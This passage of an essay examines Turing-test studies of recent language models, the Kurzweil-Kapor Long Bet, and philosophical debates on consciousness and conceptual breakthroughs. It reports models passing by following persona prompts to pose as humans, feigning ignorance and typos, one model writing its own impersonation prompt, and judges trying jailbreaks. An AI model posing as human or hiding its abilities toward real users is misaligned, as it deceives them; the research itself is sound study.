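| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
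| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

Under the study's rule, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, so it can pass because the researchers collected too few games to detect a difference. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as a check. Judges spotted it well above chance in every group, so they could tell a human from a poor imitation. LLaMa's 45 per cent with the students is still a weak pass, because it comes from 108 games. GPT-4.5's pass with the persona doesn't have this problem, since judges chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance in both groups.

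Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, so anyone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. That makes it odd to say the judges could not distinguish the model from people. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two real people might also win most of the time. They add that the human witnesses might have matched the model if told to play a slangy 19-year-old. Both points are fair, and they imply that a win rate measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, which judges can change.

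The table also shows that what Turing forecast for about 2000 had happened by 2025. Even with the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fooled judges more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute games. Turing's 30 per cent is a very low bar, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of it among the Prolific judges.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but judges asked knowledge or reasoning questions in only 12 per cent of the five-minute games. They made small talk about jobs or daily life in 61 per cent of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 per cent.

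Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences, which people have often described in the texts that models learn from. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may just have been better judges.

Judges most often based their verdicts on style (27 per cent), such as a typo, and on the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). They were more accurate when they relied on how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on what the witness did not know. Judges who thought a witness was human because it did not know something that "any AI should know" were often right. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be human thought that an AI would not be so rude.

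Judges now treat ignorance as evidence of being human, and a machine has to hide its abilities to pass. This is a problem for step 1 of the breakthrough argument, which says that passing a proper test takes human-level intelligence. The judges in this study rarely looked for intelligence, so a pass is weak evidence that the machine had it. Defending step 1 requires arguing that five minutes with these judges was not a proper test.

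### Longer games

An obvious objection is that five minutes is too short. Temtsin and colleagues add that the time is shared between two chats, and that a program can use it up with long answers. Jones and Bergen responded with the 15-minute games, in which judges could not stop early and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, or 59.3 per cent, and LLaMa won 84 of 151.

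Both models passed again, but by smaller margins than the best five-minute results. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76 per cent among Prolific judges to GPT-5's 59 per cent is hard to interpret because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa offers a cleaner comparison because the model, persona prompt and source of judges stayed the same, and it fell from 65 to 56 per cent. The difference could easily be chance. It would also fit a slow decline as conversations get longer, and if that decline continued, a two-hour interview might expose the machine. Judges split their fifteen minutes between two witnesses, so each witness got about seven and a half minutes, a sixteenth of what the Long Bet allows.

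In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test in Finnish, which they ran in May 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had predicted that judges would catch the model, because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, past the 15-minute mark. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count either way, so the model passed.

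This result is weaker evidence about long conversations than it looks. Participants played judge and witness at the same time, and judges typically asked only five questions. The 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are correct roughly two-thirds of the time. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it.

### Better judges

The judges in these studies were laypeople with no training and little reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen reply that accuracy did not depend consistently on how much judges knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. This partly answers the objection, but the knowledge was self-reported, and using a chatbot often does not make someone an expert in how it fails. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback.

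Some evidence suggests that practice would help judges. In the Finnish games, judges treated colloquial language as proof of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2 of them. The model had learned to write colloquially, and the judges did not know it could. Overall, verdicts based on linguistic cues were wrong more often than right. Verdicts based on technical knowledge of language models were more often right, but there were only 24 such exchanges, so the advantage could be due to chance. A judge who stopped trusting colloquial language would have avoided some of the mistakes. None of these experiments tested whether developers could then adjust the machines just as quickly.

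### The persona prompt

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73 to 36 per cent. Critics can say that the person who wrote the prompt passed the test, and the model only followed instructions. Temtsin and colleagues see a resemblance between Goostman and the 2024 study's prompt, which told the model to be "young and kind of sassy" and bad at maths, so that judges would expect less of it.

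Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions from somebody, and that a model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into the model, making the prompt unnecessary. They also argue that avoiding suspicious phrases is not enough to win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in half the games.

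The last answer is the best of these, but the models' dependence on the prompt did reveal a limit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human but were less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

That limit may already be gone. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The prompt it produced described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The researchers added only the length instruction. GPT-5.2 had thus produced roughly what Jones and Bergen had found by trying five prompts on seven models.

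### Tests that machines failed

Other researchers have run three-party tests in which judges identified the machine nearly every time. In a small study that Temtsin and colleagues describe, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. In their own, more careful experiment, Temtsin and colleagues put students and staff at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in separate rooms, excluded computer scientists and philosophers, and let judges talk for as long as they liked. The judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games.

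They also ran Turing's game with a man imitating a woman, which almost nobody else has done. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. On Copeland's reading of Turing, a machine has to match that score, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 3 per cent.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and they suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Their data give little support to that suspicion. Judges took about 14 minutes on average, but the length of a game did not predict whether they were right, and the few games that ended within five minutes all ended in a correct verdict. The choice of model and prompt seems a likelier explanation for the difference in results. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and prompted it to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of the persona that worked in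 San Diego. GPT-4o also did badly in San Diego when it had only the plain prompt.

Jones and Bergen cite such failures, with detection rates above 90 per cent for older models, as evidence that the three-party format is demanding. This is a fair inference, because GPT-4-Turbo would not have failed an easy test so badly. But neither side has run the experiment that would settle the dispute, which would need a recent model, a good persona, no time limit and a man-and-woman game played by people from the same population. With the 57 per cent from New Zealand as a rough benchmark, GPT-4.5 passes easily, GPT-5 passes by two points and LLaMa falls short by one. The benchmark rests on 37 games, so a more precise one could reverse either of the two narrow results.

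Two variants go beyond Turing's paper. Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a machine can imitate a particular person in front of that person's friends. They gave a language model ten years of one author's messages and tested it in ten-minute rounds. In 7 of 10 rounds, judges picked the model over a friend who was imitating the author, but in 13 of 20 they picked the real author over the model. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, and with so few rounds only a very large difference would have shown up.

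Speech has been harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified recorded spoken dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models acting as judges averaged 45 per cent.

### Where the Long Bet stands

Machines have passed the three-party test with short text conversations and lay judges, in two populations and with several models. No published test has yet combined two-hour interviews with expert judges, so nobody knows whether a current model would meet the Metaculus standard. The Long Bet is also open, with no public record of an official session or of a concession by Kapor.

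The stake is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (*Bet 1*, 2002). Metaculus forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) have given Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

Kurzweil, the other committee members and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can each call for a session at any time. Kurzweil has good reasons to wait, because a committee member who calls an early session has to find the money for it, and this rule doesn't apply to the final session in 2029. The foundation also doesn't have to hold more than two early sessions, and a later model is likely to be a better imitator. The lack of a session so far is therefore not evidence that current machines would fail one.

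## Whether passing requires consciousness or a theory of it

Kapor bet against a pass by 2029 largely because he thinks computers lack the consciousness that people have, and he expects a clever judge to notice the difference. If he is right, the machines that won short games against lay judges will fail the long interviews of the Long Bet, even with better personas.

His reasoning also bears on the breakthrough argument. In its stronger version, step 2 says that building a human-level machine takes a new idea about consciousness as well as one about intelligence. This version runs together three claims:

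- (a) A machine must be conscious to pass the test.
- (b) The people who build it must understand consciousness.
- (c) The people who build it must understand intelligence.

McCarthy's version of the argument depends only on (c), so it could hold even if consciousness turned out to be irrelevant. The stronger version depends on (b), because a conceptual breakthrough is a change in what people know, and (a) concerns only what the machine is like.

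### Making a mind without a theory of one

Even if a machine has to be conscious to pass the Turing test, it doesn't follow that its engineers need a theory of consciousness to build it. Parents produce conscious children without such a theory, and conscious animals evolved before anyone existed who could have one.

Turing (1950) came close to this point when he answered the objection that only God can give a soul. He wrote that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. He also had to exclude people "born in the usual manner" from his definition of a machine. In the same passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, he allowed for a machine that works even though its builders, having used a largely experimental method, cannot satisfactorily describe how.

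One could reply that engineers may need a theory in practice, because they don't inherit a working mechanism as parents do, or have the hundreds of millions of years that evolution had. This is a reasonable worry about how far trial and error can get, but the developers of neural networks also use a kind of trial and error. Training adjusts the connections until the output improves, and nobody specifies the resulting arrangement. If some such arrangement is enough for consciousness, a machine could become conscious without anyone intending it.

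Kurzweil's view of consciousness allows for this. In a 2006 debate at MIT with the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, he said that consciousness is an emergent property of a complex system and does not depend on what the system is made of (transcript in KurzweilAI, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, 2006). Gelernter agreed that consciousness is emergent but thought that the brain's chemistry might matter. He compared the problem to the search for a cheaper source of ultramarine, a pigment made from the stone lapis lazuli. For centuries nobody could promise that another source existed, until French chemists made a substitute in the nineteenth century.

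Gelernter also insisted that a theory of the human mind must explain consciousness. He was talking about science and philosophy, though, and said that anyone with a purely practical goal could forget about consciousness. Winning a conversation game is a practical goal, so his claim does not amount to (b).

The ultramarine story shows how (a) could support the conclusion of the breakthrough argument even if (b) is false. Suppose that passing requires consciousness and that nobody knows what produces it. Someone who extends a trend in computing power then cannot tell whether it leads to a conscious machine or only to a faster unconscious one. Engineers might build a conscious machine without a theory of consciousness, but forecasters would need one to predict when that would happen.

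### Kapor's argument from experience

Kapor defends (a) in *Why I Think I Will Win*. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have bodies, live in constant contact with their surroundings, feel emotions and are aware of themselves.
2. Computers have no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness.
3. Without these, a computer cannot have human experiences.
4. Without human experiences, a computer cannot fool a smart judge who sets out to expose it by asking about them.
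5. So a smart judge will expose the computer.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, but "aware of themselves" can mean two things. In his reply to Kapor, Kurzweil separated the performance side of consciousness, such as self-reflection, from its "ultimate ontological reality". He saw no reason why a machine could not build a model of itself and of its relations with others. Turing had similarly argued in 1950 that a machine can be its own subject matter when it helps to write its own programs or predicts what a change to its structure would do. A judge who asks about self-knowledge can observe only the performance side.

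Kurzweil replied to the second premise that machines would have bodies too, both real and virtual. The language models that passed had no bodies, so passing did not require one. Kapor's denial that computers have feelings or awareness is harder to assess. Many people share it, but he gives no evidence for it, and people disagree about what would count as evidence. The third premise is close to true by definition, since something that has never tasted anything has not experienced tasting a strawberry.

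The fourth premise is the weak one, because someone can lack an experience and still talk about it convincingly. Male novelists write about childbirth, and actors who have never hurt anyone play murderers. They can do this because other people have described what it is like. A judge in a Turing test sees only text, so an experience matters only if it affects the text in a way that nothing else could. Language models learn from vast numbers of texts by people who have had the experiences. Kapor anticipated this kind of reply and argued that most such knowledge never gets written down.

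Even Gelernter, who thinks it virtually impossible to build consciousness out of software, accepts that a machine could give the right answer. He said that a computer asked whether it likes strawberries could lie and say yes. He objects that this answer would be empty, because the computer has never eaten or liked anything. But a judge would have no way to tell.

A better argument is that lack of experience is a handicap. Kurzweil conceded that an invented life story is harder to defend than a real one, even for a person, and he concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass a valid test. Turing thought it would be idiotic to try to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that its inability to enjoy them would contribute to other disabilities, such as difficulty making friends with people. A long interview might reveal these disabilities. Still, a machine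 can compensate by being better at something else. In the Long Bet, the handicap may also be smaller than it sounds, since the human foils may invent life stories too.

The published tests count against the fourth premise, at least for short games. Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose the machine, but in the study by Jones and Bergen they were among the least effective questions that judges asked. His view gets slight support from the students in that study, who caught the models a little more often than the online participants did. UC San Diego suggests that this may be because students could quiz each other about their campus. But that advantage probably came from local knowledge, which a machine could pick up from a campus newspaper without feeling anything, and GPT-4.5 beat the students anyway.

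Kapor can answer that these were not smart judges. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, similarly argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many people does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge. That is fair, and nobody has yet run the test that would settle it. But if experts expose the machine in 2029 with jailbreaks and bizarre messages, the tactics that worked best in San Diego, Kapor will win the bet for the wrong reason. The machine will have failed mostly because of a quirk in its training rather than its lack of human experience.

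### No detector for experience

In the MIT debate, Kurzweil distinguished two meanings of "conscious". He said a machine has to be "apparently conscious" to pass, and that this takes a command of emotion, which he considers the most intelligent thing people do. Whether the machine has subjective experience is a separate question, and he thinks science cannot answer it because any consciousness detector would have philosophical assumptions built into it. He joked that the philosopher John Searle's detector would check for human neurotransmitters and Daniel Dennett's for self-reflection.

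Kurzweil has taken this position for years. In a letter to the New York Review of Books about Searle, he wrote that we cannot measure subjective experience objectively. In Edge's *One Half of an Argument*, he says that we observe only other people's behaviour, never their experience. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who moderated the debate, asked Kurzweil and Gelernter what would change their minds about machine consciousness, neither could say, and Gelernter admitted that he knew of no general test.

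Judges in a Turing test have even less evidence than a scientist with a brain scanner. They can detect only that something is wrong with the text, not that experience is missing. So (a) can be true only if experience allows people to write something that no unconscious machine could write. Gelernter's own definition rules this out, because he uses "consciousness" for private mental states with no visible functions or consequences, and such states cannot help anyone pass a test.

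Kurzweil's reply does not refute (a), however. Experience may have effects even if nobody can measure it. Perhaps feeling enables people to talk as they do, and no unfeeling machine could match them. Anyone who believes this can treat every pass as a sign that the machine was conscious, so no number of passes would refute the claim. Kapor cannot respond this way, because he also holds that computers have no awareness. His two beliefs together imply that no computer will pass a test with smart judges, and he deserves credit for betting money on the result.

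### Jefferson's sonnet

The demand that a machine have real feelings is older than the Turing test. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not agree that a machine equals a brain until one wrote a sonnet or a concerto out of real thoughts and feelings, and not by "the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Jefferson thought no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or be warmed by flattery.

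Jefferson's remarks count against Kapor's view, though the two seem to agree. Jefferson wanted a machine to really feel, which the test cannot check. He accepted that a machine could signal feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance". If that is so, a machine can seem to feel without feeling, and (a) is probably false.

Turing replied that in its extreme form this view leads to solipsism. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than argue about this endlessly, and Turing wanted to extend the convention to machines.

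Turing then imagined an oral examination on the sonnet. The examiner asks why the poet wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner proposes "a winter's day", which would. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could continue answering like this an easy contrivance.

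Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* compares this examination to the conversations that people now have with ChatGPT. Turing expected that most of Jefferson's supporters would rather give up their objection than become solipsists, but many people who have had such conversations still deny that the machine feels anything. Gelernter pointed out that we credit a sleeping stranger with a mind, even though the stranger is doing nothing, because we can see a creature like ourselves. Someone can therefore consistently doubt that machines have minds, because machines are so unlike us, while believing that other people do.

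This need not undermine Turing's case for the test. He admitted there was a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think people had to solve it before they could answer the question in his paper. He was writing about how to judge a machine, not how to build one. But he also planned to educate a child-machine whose teacher would largely not understand its workings, so he probably rejected (b) as well.

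The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad reads Turing's remark as an open concession. In *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)*, Harnad (2025) distinguishes the other-minds problem, which is how to tell whether another being feels, from the hard problem, which is how to explain why anything feels. He thinks a machine that nobody could tell from a person over a whole lifetime would come close enough to settling the first problem. It would leave the hard problem unsolved, because its builders could have reproduced everything people do without knowing why doing it feels like anything. On this view, engineers could complete Turing's programme without the theory that (b) demands.

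### The Chinese room and Block's machine

Some of the best-known reasons for rejecting (a) come from philosophers who doubt that computers have minds. In a thought experiment Searle published in 1980, he sits in a room while people push pieces of paper with Chinese characters under the door. He knows no Chinese, but a book of instructions tells him which characters to send back. To the people outside, he seems to speak perfect Chinese. Yet he writes, in a passage that Popular Science quotes, "I still understand nothing".

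Searle argued against the theory that thinking is nothing more than running the right program. If that were true, anything that ran the program would understand Chinese, including Searle. A French account of the argument on Harnad's blog, published with *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, explains why he puts himself in the room. Normally nobody can look inside another mind, but Searle runs the program himself, so he can report directly that no understanding comes with it. Gelernter used a similar argument at MIT. He said he could imagine working through any program by hand and could see powerful but unconscious intelligence coming out of it, but no new consciousness.

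Searle's critics often reply that he is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Kurzweil thinks the rules would have to be immensely complex to answer unexpected questions, and that consciousness could emerge from this complexity. He also argues that Searle's reasoning would imply that no brain could understand anything, since each neuron only shuffles chemicals.

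This reply is harder to make about the machine Ned Block described in a 1981 paper. The machine stores a sensible response to everything a judge could type in a conversation of limited length, given what has come before, and it simply looks up each response and prints it. It would pass the test, but it does no complex processing from which anything could emerge, and few people would call it intelligent, let alone conscious. Philosophers usually use the example to argue against the idea that good conversation guarantees intelligence, so it also casts doubt on step 1 of the breakthrough argument.

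Both Searle and Block assume that a system could hold a perfect conversation without understanding it. If their arguments succeed, consciousness is not strictly necessary for passing, and (a) is false. If Searle's argument instead fails because the room does understand, Kapor cannot simply assume that a computer running the right program would lack awareness.

Kapor's best response is to deny that anyone could ever build the machines in these stories. He would be right about Block's machine. Suppose a judge types only 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each. The machine would need an entry for each of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Kurzweil also complained in the debate that Searle's room was unrealistic. Gelernter answered that this is why philosophers use thought experiments. That is a good answer for Searle's purpose, but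 it doesn't much help a forecaster, who wants to know about machines that engineers can build. So a weaker form of (a) is still possible, that any machine people could actually build would have to be conscious to pass, and only experience with real machines can test it.

### What the passes show about consciousness

GPT-4.5 passed a short Turing test with lay judges, so either it was conscious or a machine can pass such a test without being conscious. The result does not show which. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Jones and Bergen warn against treating a pass as proof of consciousness. Jones told Popular Science that most people would want criteria for consciousness that go beyond behaviour, since we can imagine something that behaves like a conscious being without having any experience.

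The way the models won makes the second explanation more plausible. Judges relied mostly on style and social manner. Bergen says the models succeeded because they made mistakes the way a person would, and he thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A typo in the right place makes a witness seem human whether or not the witness feels anything. A longer test with better judges might depend on something deeper, but someone would have to say what that is and why only a conscious being could supply it.

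The case against (b) is much stronger, because it holds whether or not GPT-4.5 is conscious. Its developers had no agreed theory of consciousness to work from. Only two years earlier, the neuroscientist Christof Koch had conceded a 25-year-old bet that scientists would by then have found a clear signature of consciousness in the brain. Yet OpenAI and Meta both built models that passed. Either the models passed without being conscious, or their developers created consciousness without understanding it, much as parents do. So the tests that machines have passed so far did not require a breakthrough in the theory of consciousness. The Long Bet could still require one, but Kapor's essay gives no reason to think so, because he argues that the machine needs experience, not that its builders need a theory.

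### What philosophers made of the results

Most of the philosophers and scientists who have written about these results think the models are not conscious. If they are right, (a) is false for short tests. Their reasons vary in strength. Mono (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test, Failing Consciousness*, argues that language models such as GPT-4.5 lack both subjective experience and a unified self. He relies partly on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how closely the parts of a system work together, and on global workspace theory, which ties it to the sharing of information across a system. Researchers have not agreed on either theory, so any conclusion based on them is provisional.

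William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, leaves subjective experience out of his account of the test. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), he argues that the test was always about how people react to a machine that seems intelligent, not about what intelligence is. He compares it to a television cooking contest, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food. In one of his examples, a user pretended to be Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA. The program happened to repeat one of the user's earlier remarks at the right moment, and the user saw the play in a new way, though the insight was entirely the user's own.

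Rapaport divides judges into credulous ones, who chat and take the machine at face value, and incredulous ones, who know what to look for. He thinks that language models pass with the first group and fail with the second. His incredulous judge, who is similar to Kapor's smart judge, would check for eighteen requirements, including making plans of one's own, remembering earlier conversations and caring about truth. He warns that models improve so fast that they may already meet some of these. One requirement is that the system be aware of what it is saying, by which he means that it should use its own output as feedback. He adds that this need not involve consciousness. So on his account, even a demanding judge could be looking almost entirely for abilities.

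Harnad is surer than most that language models feel nothing. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* he writes that he is as confident of this as he is that other people do feel. He regards their performance as cheating because it draws on the words of countless people who did have experiences. He suggests that the models fool people because, for as long as language had existed, only humans could hold a conversation, so people had no reason to develop a defence against imitators.

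Harnad's confidence rests partly on empathy, which is a weak point. He put his view to Anthropic's model Claude and received the objection that his denial relies on the same empathy that he thinks misleads people who believe in a chatbot's feelings. Harnad replied that he was tempted not to contest this, then returned to the point about cheating. That point explains how a machine could talk about feelings without having any, which Kapor thought impossible, but it does not show that the machine has none.

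Harnad does accept something like (a) for a much harder test. In a post alongside *Propositionality*, he writes that a robot would be sentient if it could do and say everything a person can, for a lifetime, without anyone being able to tell the difference. He doubts that engineers could build such a robot by adding cameras and arms to a language model, and thinks it would have to learn about the world before it learned language, as children do. The Long Bet requires none of this, since its candidates only type and each is interviewed for only six hours per trial. Even for the robot, Harnad does not make success depend on a theory of consciousness. He expects the robot to feel, but says he has no idea why it would have to.

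## Whether a conceptual breakthrough was needed

Nobody needed a theory of consciousness to build the machines that passed short Turing tests. This doesn't settle McCarthy's version of step 2, in which the missing ideas are about intelligence. Paul Allen, David Deutsch and Mitchell Kapor each gave reasons why engineers could not build a humanlike machine with the ideas they already had. They first gave these reasons before large language models existed, so how engineers built those models is a fair test of them.

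### What counts as a breakthrough

People easily confuse a conceptual breakthrough with more power, refinement or scientific explanation. The history of the steam engine has examples of all four. A bigger boiler gives more power. The engineer John Smeaton refined existing engines, roughly doubling their efficiency by adjusting the proportions of their parts. James Watt's idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel was a conceptual breakthrough, because the old design cooled and reheated its cylinder at every stroke, and no adjustment could stop that. The scientific explanation, thermodynamics, came more than half a century after Watt's idea. So people can have the idea that makes a machine possible long before anyone can explain the machine. Allen and Deutsch both expected that, for minds, the explanation would come first.

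Once a technology exists, one can ask whether older methods would have succeeded with more computing power and years of tuning. If so, the new idea only saved time and was not a breakthrough. A breakthrough must also be an idea that people could not have stated beforehand. This is harder to judge because, in hindsight, someone had usually stated part of it.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) disputed Kurzweil's forecast that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, would arrive around 2045. The singularity would require much more than passing the Turing test, but most of their reasoning applies to any machine with human-level intelligence.

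Allen and Greaves asked where the software would come from. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, outlines their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. The outline lists the possible sources as a detailed science of the brain, a copy of a brain, or an equivalent that engineers build from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to produce the software by 2045.

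They argued that brain science would be too slow because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They also wrote that science advances through unpredictable flashes of insight, and that truly significant conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". This is almost word for word step 3 of the breakthrough argument, but they supported it with only a few examples, such as the discovery that the brain can rewire itself.

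The same ignorance would hinder an attempt to copy a brain. Allen and Greaves pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats this comparison. Allen and Greaves also thought that AI programs built from scratch were too brittle. A program of the time could not work out that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance.

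That last example no longer holds, because any current chatbot can make the inference. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion from 2011, a commenter guessed that by the time a program could do so, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Allen and Greaves had picked a sensible test of common sense, but machines passed it without what the two had called "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

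Before this happened, AI Impacts identified the weak point in Allen and Greaves's argument, which was that they gave no measure of how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without one, nobody can tell whether slow progress will miss a particular date.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was playing on. The blog Al Fin printed long extracts from both sides in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). Kurzweil's main argument in the extracts compares research to a gas. Nobody can predict where one particle will go, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He says the overall trend in research is likewise predictable, even though each project is not.

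The gas analogy is stronger the more ideas a project still needs. Suppose the ideas must come one after another, and each arrives at random at the same average rate. If *n* ideas are needed, the standard deviation of the total waiting time is 1/√*n* of its average. For a million small contributions that is a tenth of a per cent, so the total time is predictable, like the behaviour of a gas. For four large ones it is half the average, so a project expected to take forty years could easily take twenty or sixty. Kurzweil's reply therefore works for the price of computing, which depends on a great many small improvements, but Allen and Greaves were talking about software that might depend on a few big ideas.

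Al Fin's blogger found the reply facile, and took Kurzweil to be saying that people will solve all future problems because they have solved past ones. But Kurzweil gave a better answer in passing in the same extracts, where he noted that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. Lincoln Cannon made this point central to *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that engineers could scan a brain and run the model without knowing how it thinks, just as people think without knowing how they do it. He was wrong about the method, since nobody has built a conversational machine that way, but right that builders don't need to understand how the brain thinks.

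### Explanations that nobody can specify

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thought the missing idea was philosophical. He argued this in an essay for the magazine Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shortened version. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all the mental abilities characteristic of people. Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he wrote that in 2012 nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

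Deutsch blames a mistake about how knowledge grows. He thinks AI researchers picture the mind as a device that turns experiences and rewards into ideas. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses. He argues that programmers will not know what they are trying to build until somebody understands that process in detail. He compares them to people who expect skyscrapers "to learn to fly if we build them tall enough", a line quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014).

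David Deutsch's most interesting argument is that programmers cannot specify a program that creates new explanations by listing its outputs. They can specify a temperature converter by saying which output should follow each input. This doesn't work for a program meant to find a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, because the programmer would already need the explanation to list the acceptable outputs. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes this passage and a related one about the Turing test. Deutsch says programmers cannot evolve a thinking program by automated trial and error either, because something has to judge the attempts, and the judge would need the ability that the program lacks.

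In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concluded that programmers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He also saw no reason to think that a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer is closer to being a person.

A LessWrong commenter objected that one can check an explanation against the data without knowing it in advance, so a program could generate hypotheses and test them. Making this efficient, the commenter argued, would be a problem for engineering rather than philosophy. Another commenter answered that calling creativity "just search" is as unhelpful as calling dark matter "just physics", because a blind search would never finish. The objection shows that a programmer can specify a goal without listing the answers. Deutsch's argument doesn't settle whether a fast enough search needs a new idea, which is a question about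 search methods.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, also replied to Deutsch in 2012. He agreed that AGI was possible but denied that philosophy was delaying it. He blamed weak hardware, insufficient funding, and the difficulty of getting many different components to work together as one mind. If Goertzel was right, the date depended mostly on funding and hardware, which people can forecast to some extent. He was right about both, at least for conversation. His emphasis on integration seems less justified, since the models that passed are each a single large network rather than an assembly of specialised parts.

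Deutsch thought that "just a single idea" might be missing, so he did not conclude that AGI was far away. He argued that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the recipe for it must fit into the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that humans may have one ingredient that chimpanzees lack, but that it may be useless without the others that both species share. Like Kurzweil's estimate from the genome, Deutsch's argument limits the size of the idea but gives no way to predict when someone will have it.

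io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* reported Deutsch as calling for a breakthrough about both cognition and consciousness. That makes him sound closer to Kapor than he is. He does think that subjective sensation is bound up with the problem, but the idea he wants is about how minds create explanations.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Kapor objects that a machine could not learn much of what people know. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, he grants that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win at *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on storing and recalling facts. But he argues that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn that way is tacit, meaning that they know it without ever putting it into words, so it is not in books. In his view, a machine that had read a whole library would be a kind of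 idiot savant, and a judge would expose it by asking about the things it "does not know and cannot know".

Kapor's argument would support step 2, though he doesn't mention breakthroughs here. If no amount of reading can supply the knowledge, more text and faster computers won't help, and someone has to find another way for machines to acquire it.

Just because nobody states something, it doesn't follow that nobody could learn it from text. Hardly anyone writes down that wet laundry is heavier than dry laundry, but people who write about carrying laundry in from the rain take it for granted, and this affects which words they choose. A system that has to predict those words, across millions of such passages, does better if it somehow takes account of the weight. Some tacit knowledge probably leaves no such trace. A language model cannot learn to ride a bicycle from text, but a Turing test only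 requires it to talk like someone who can.

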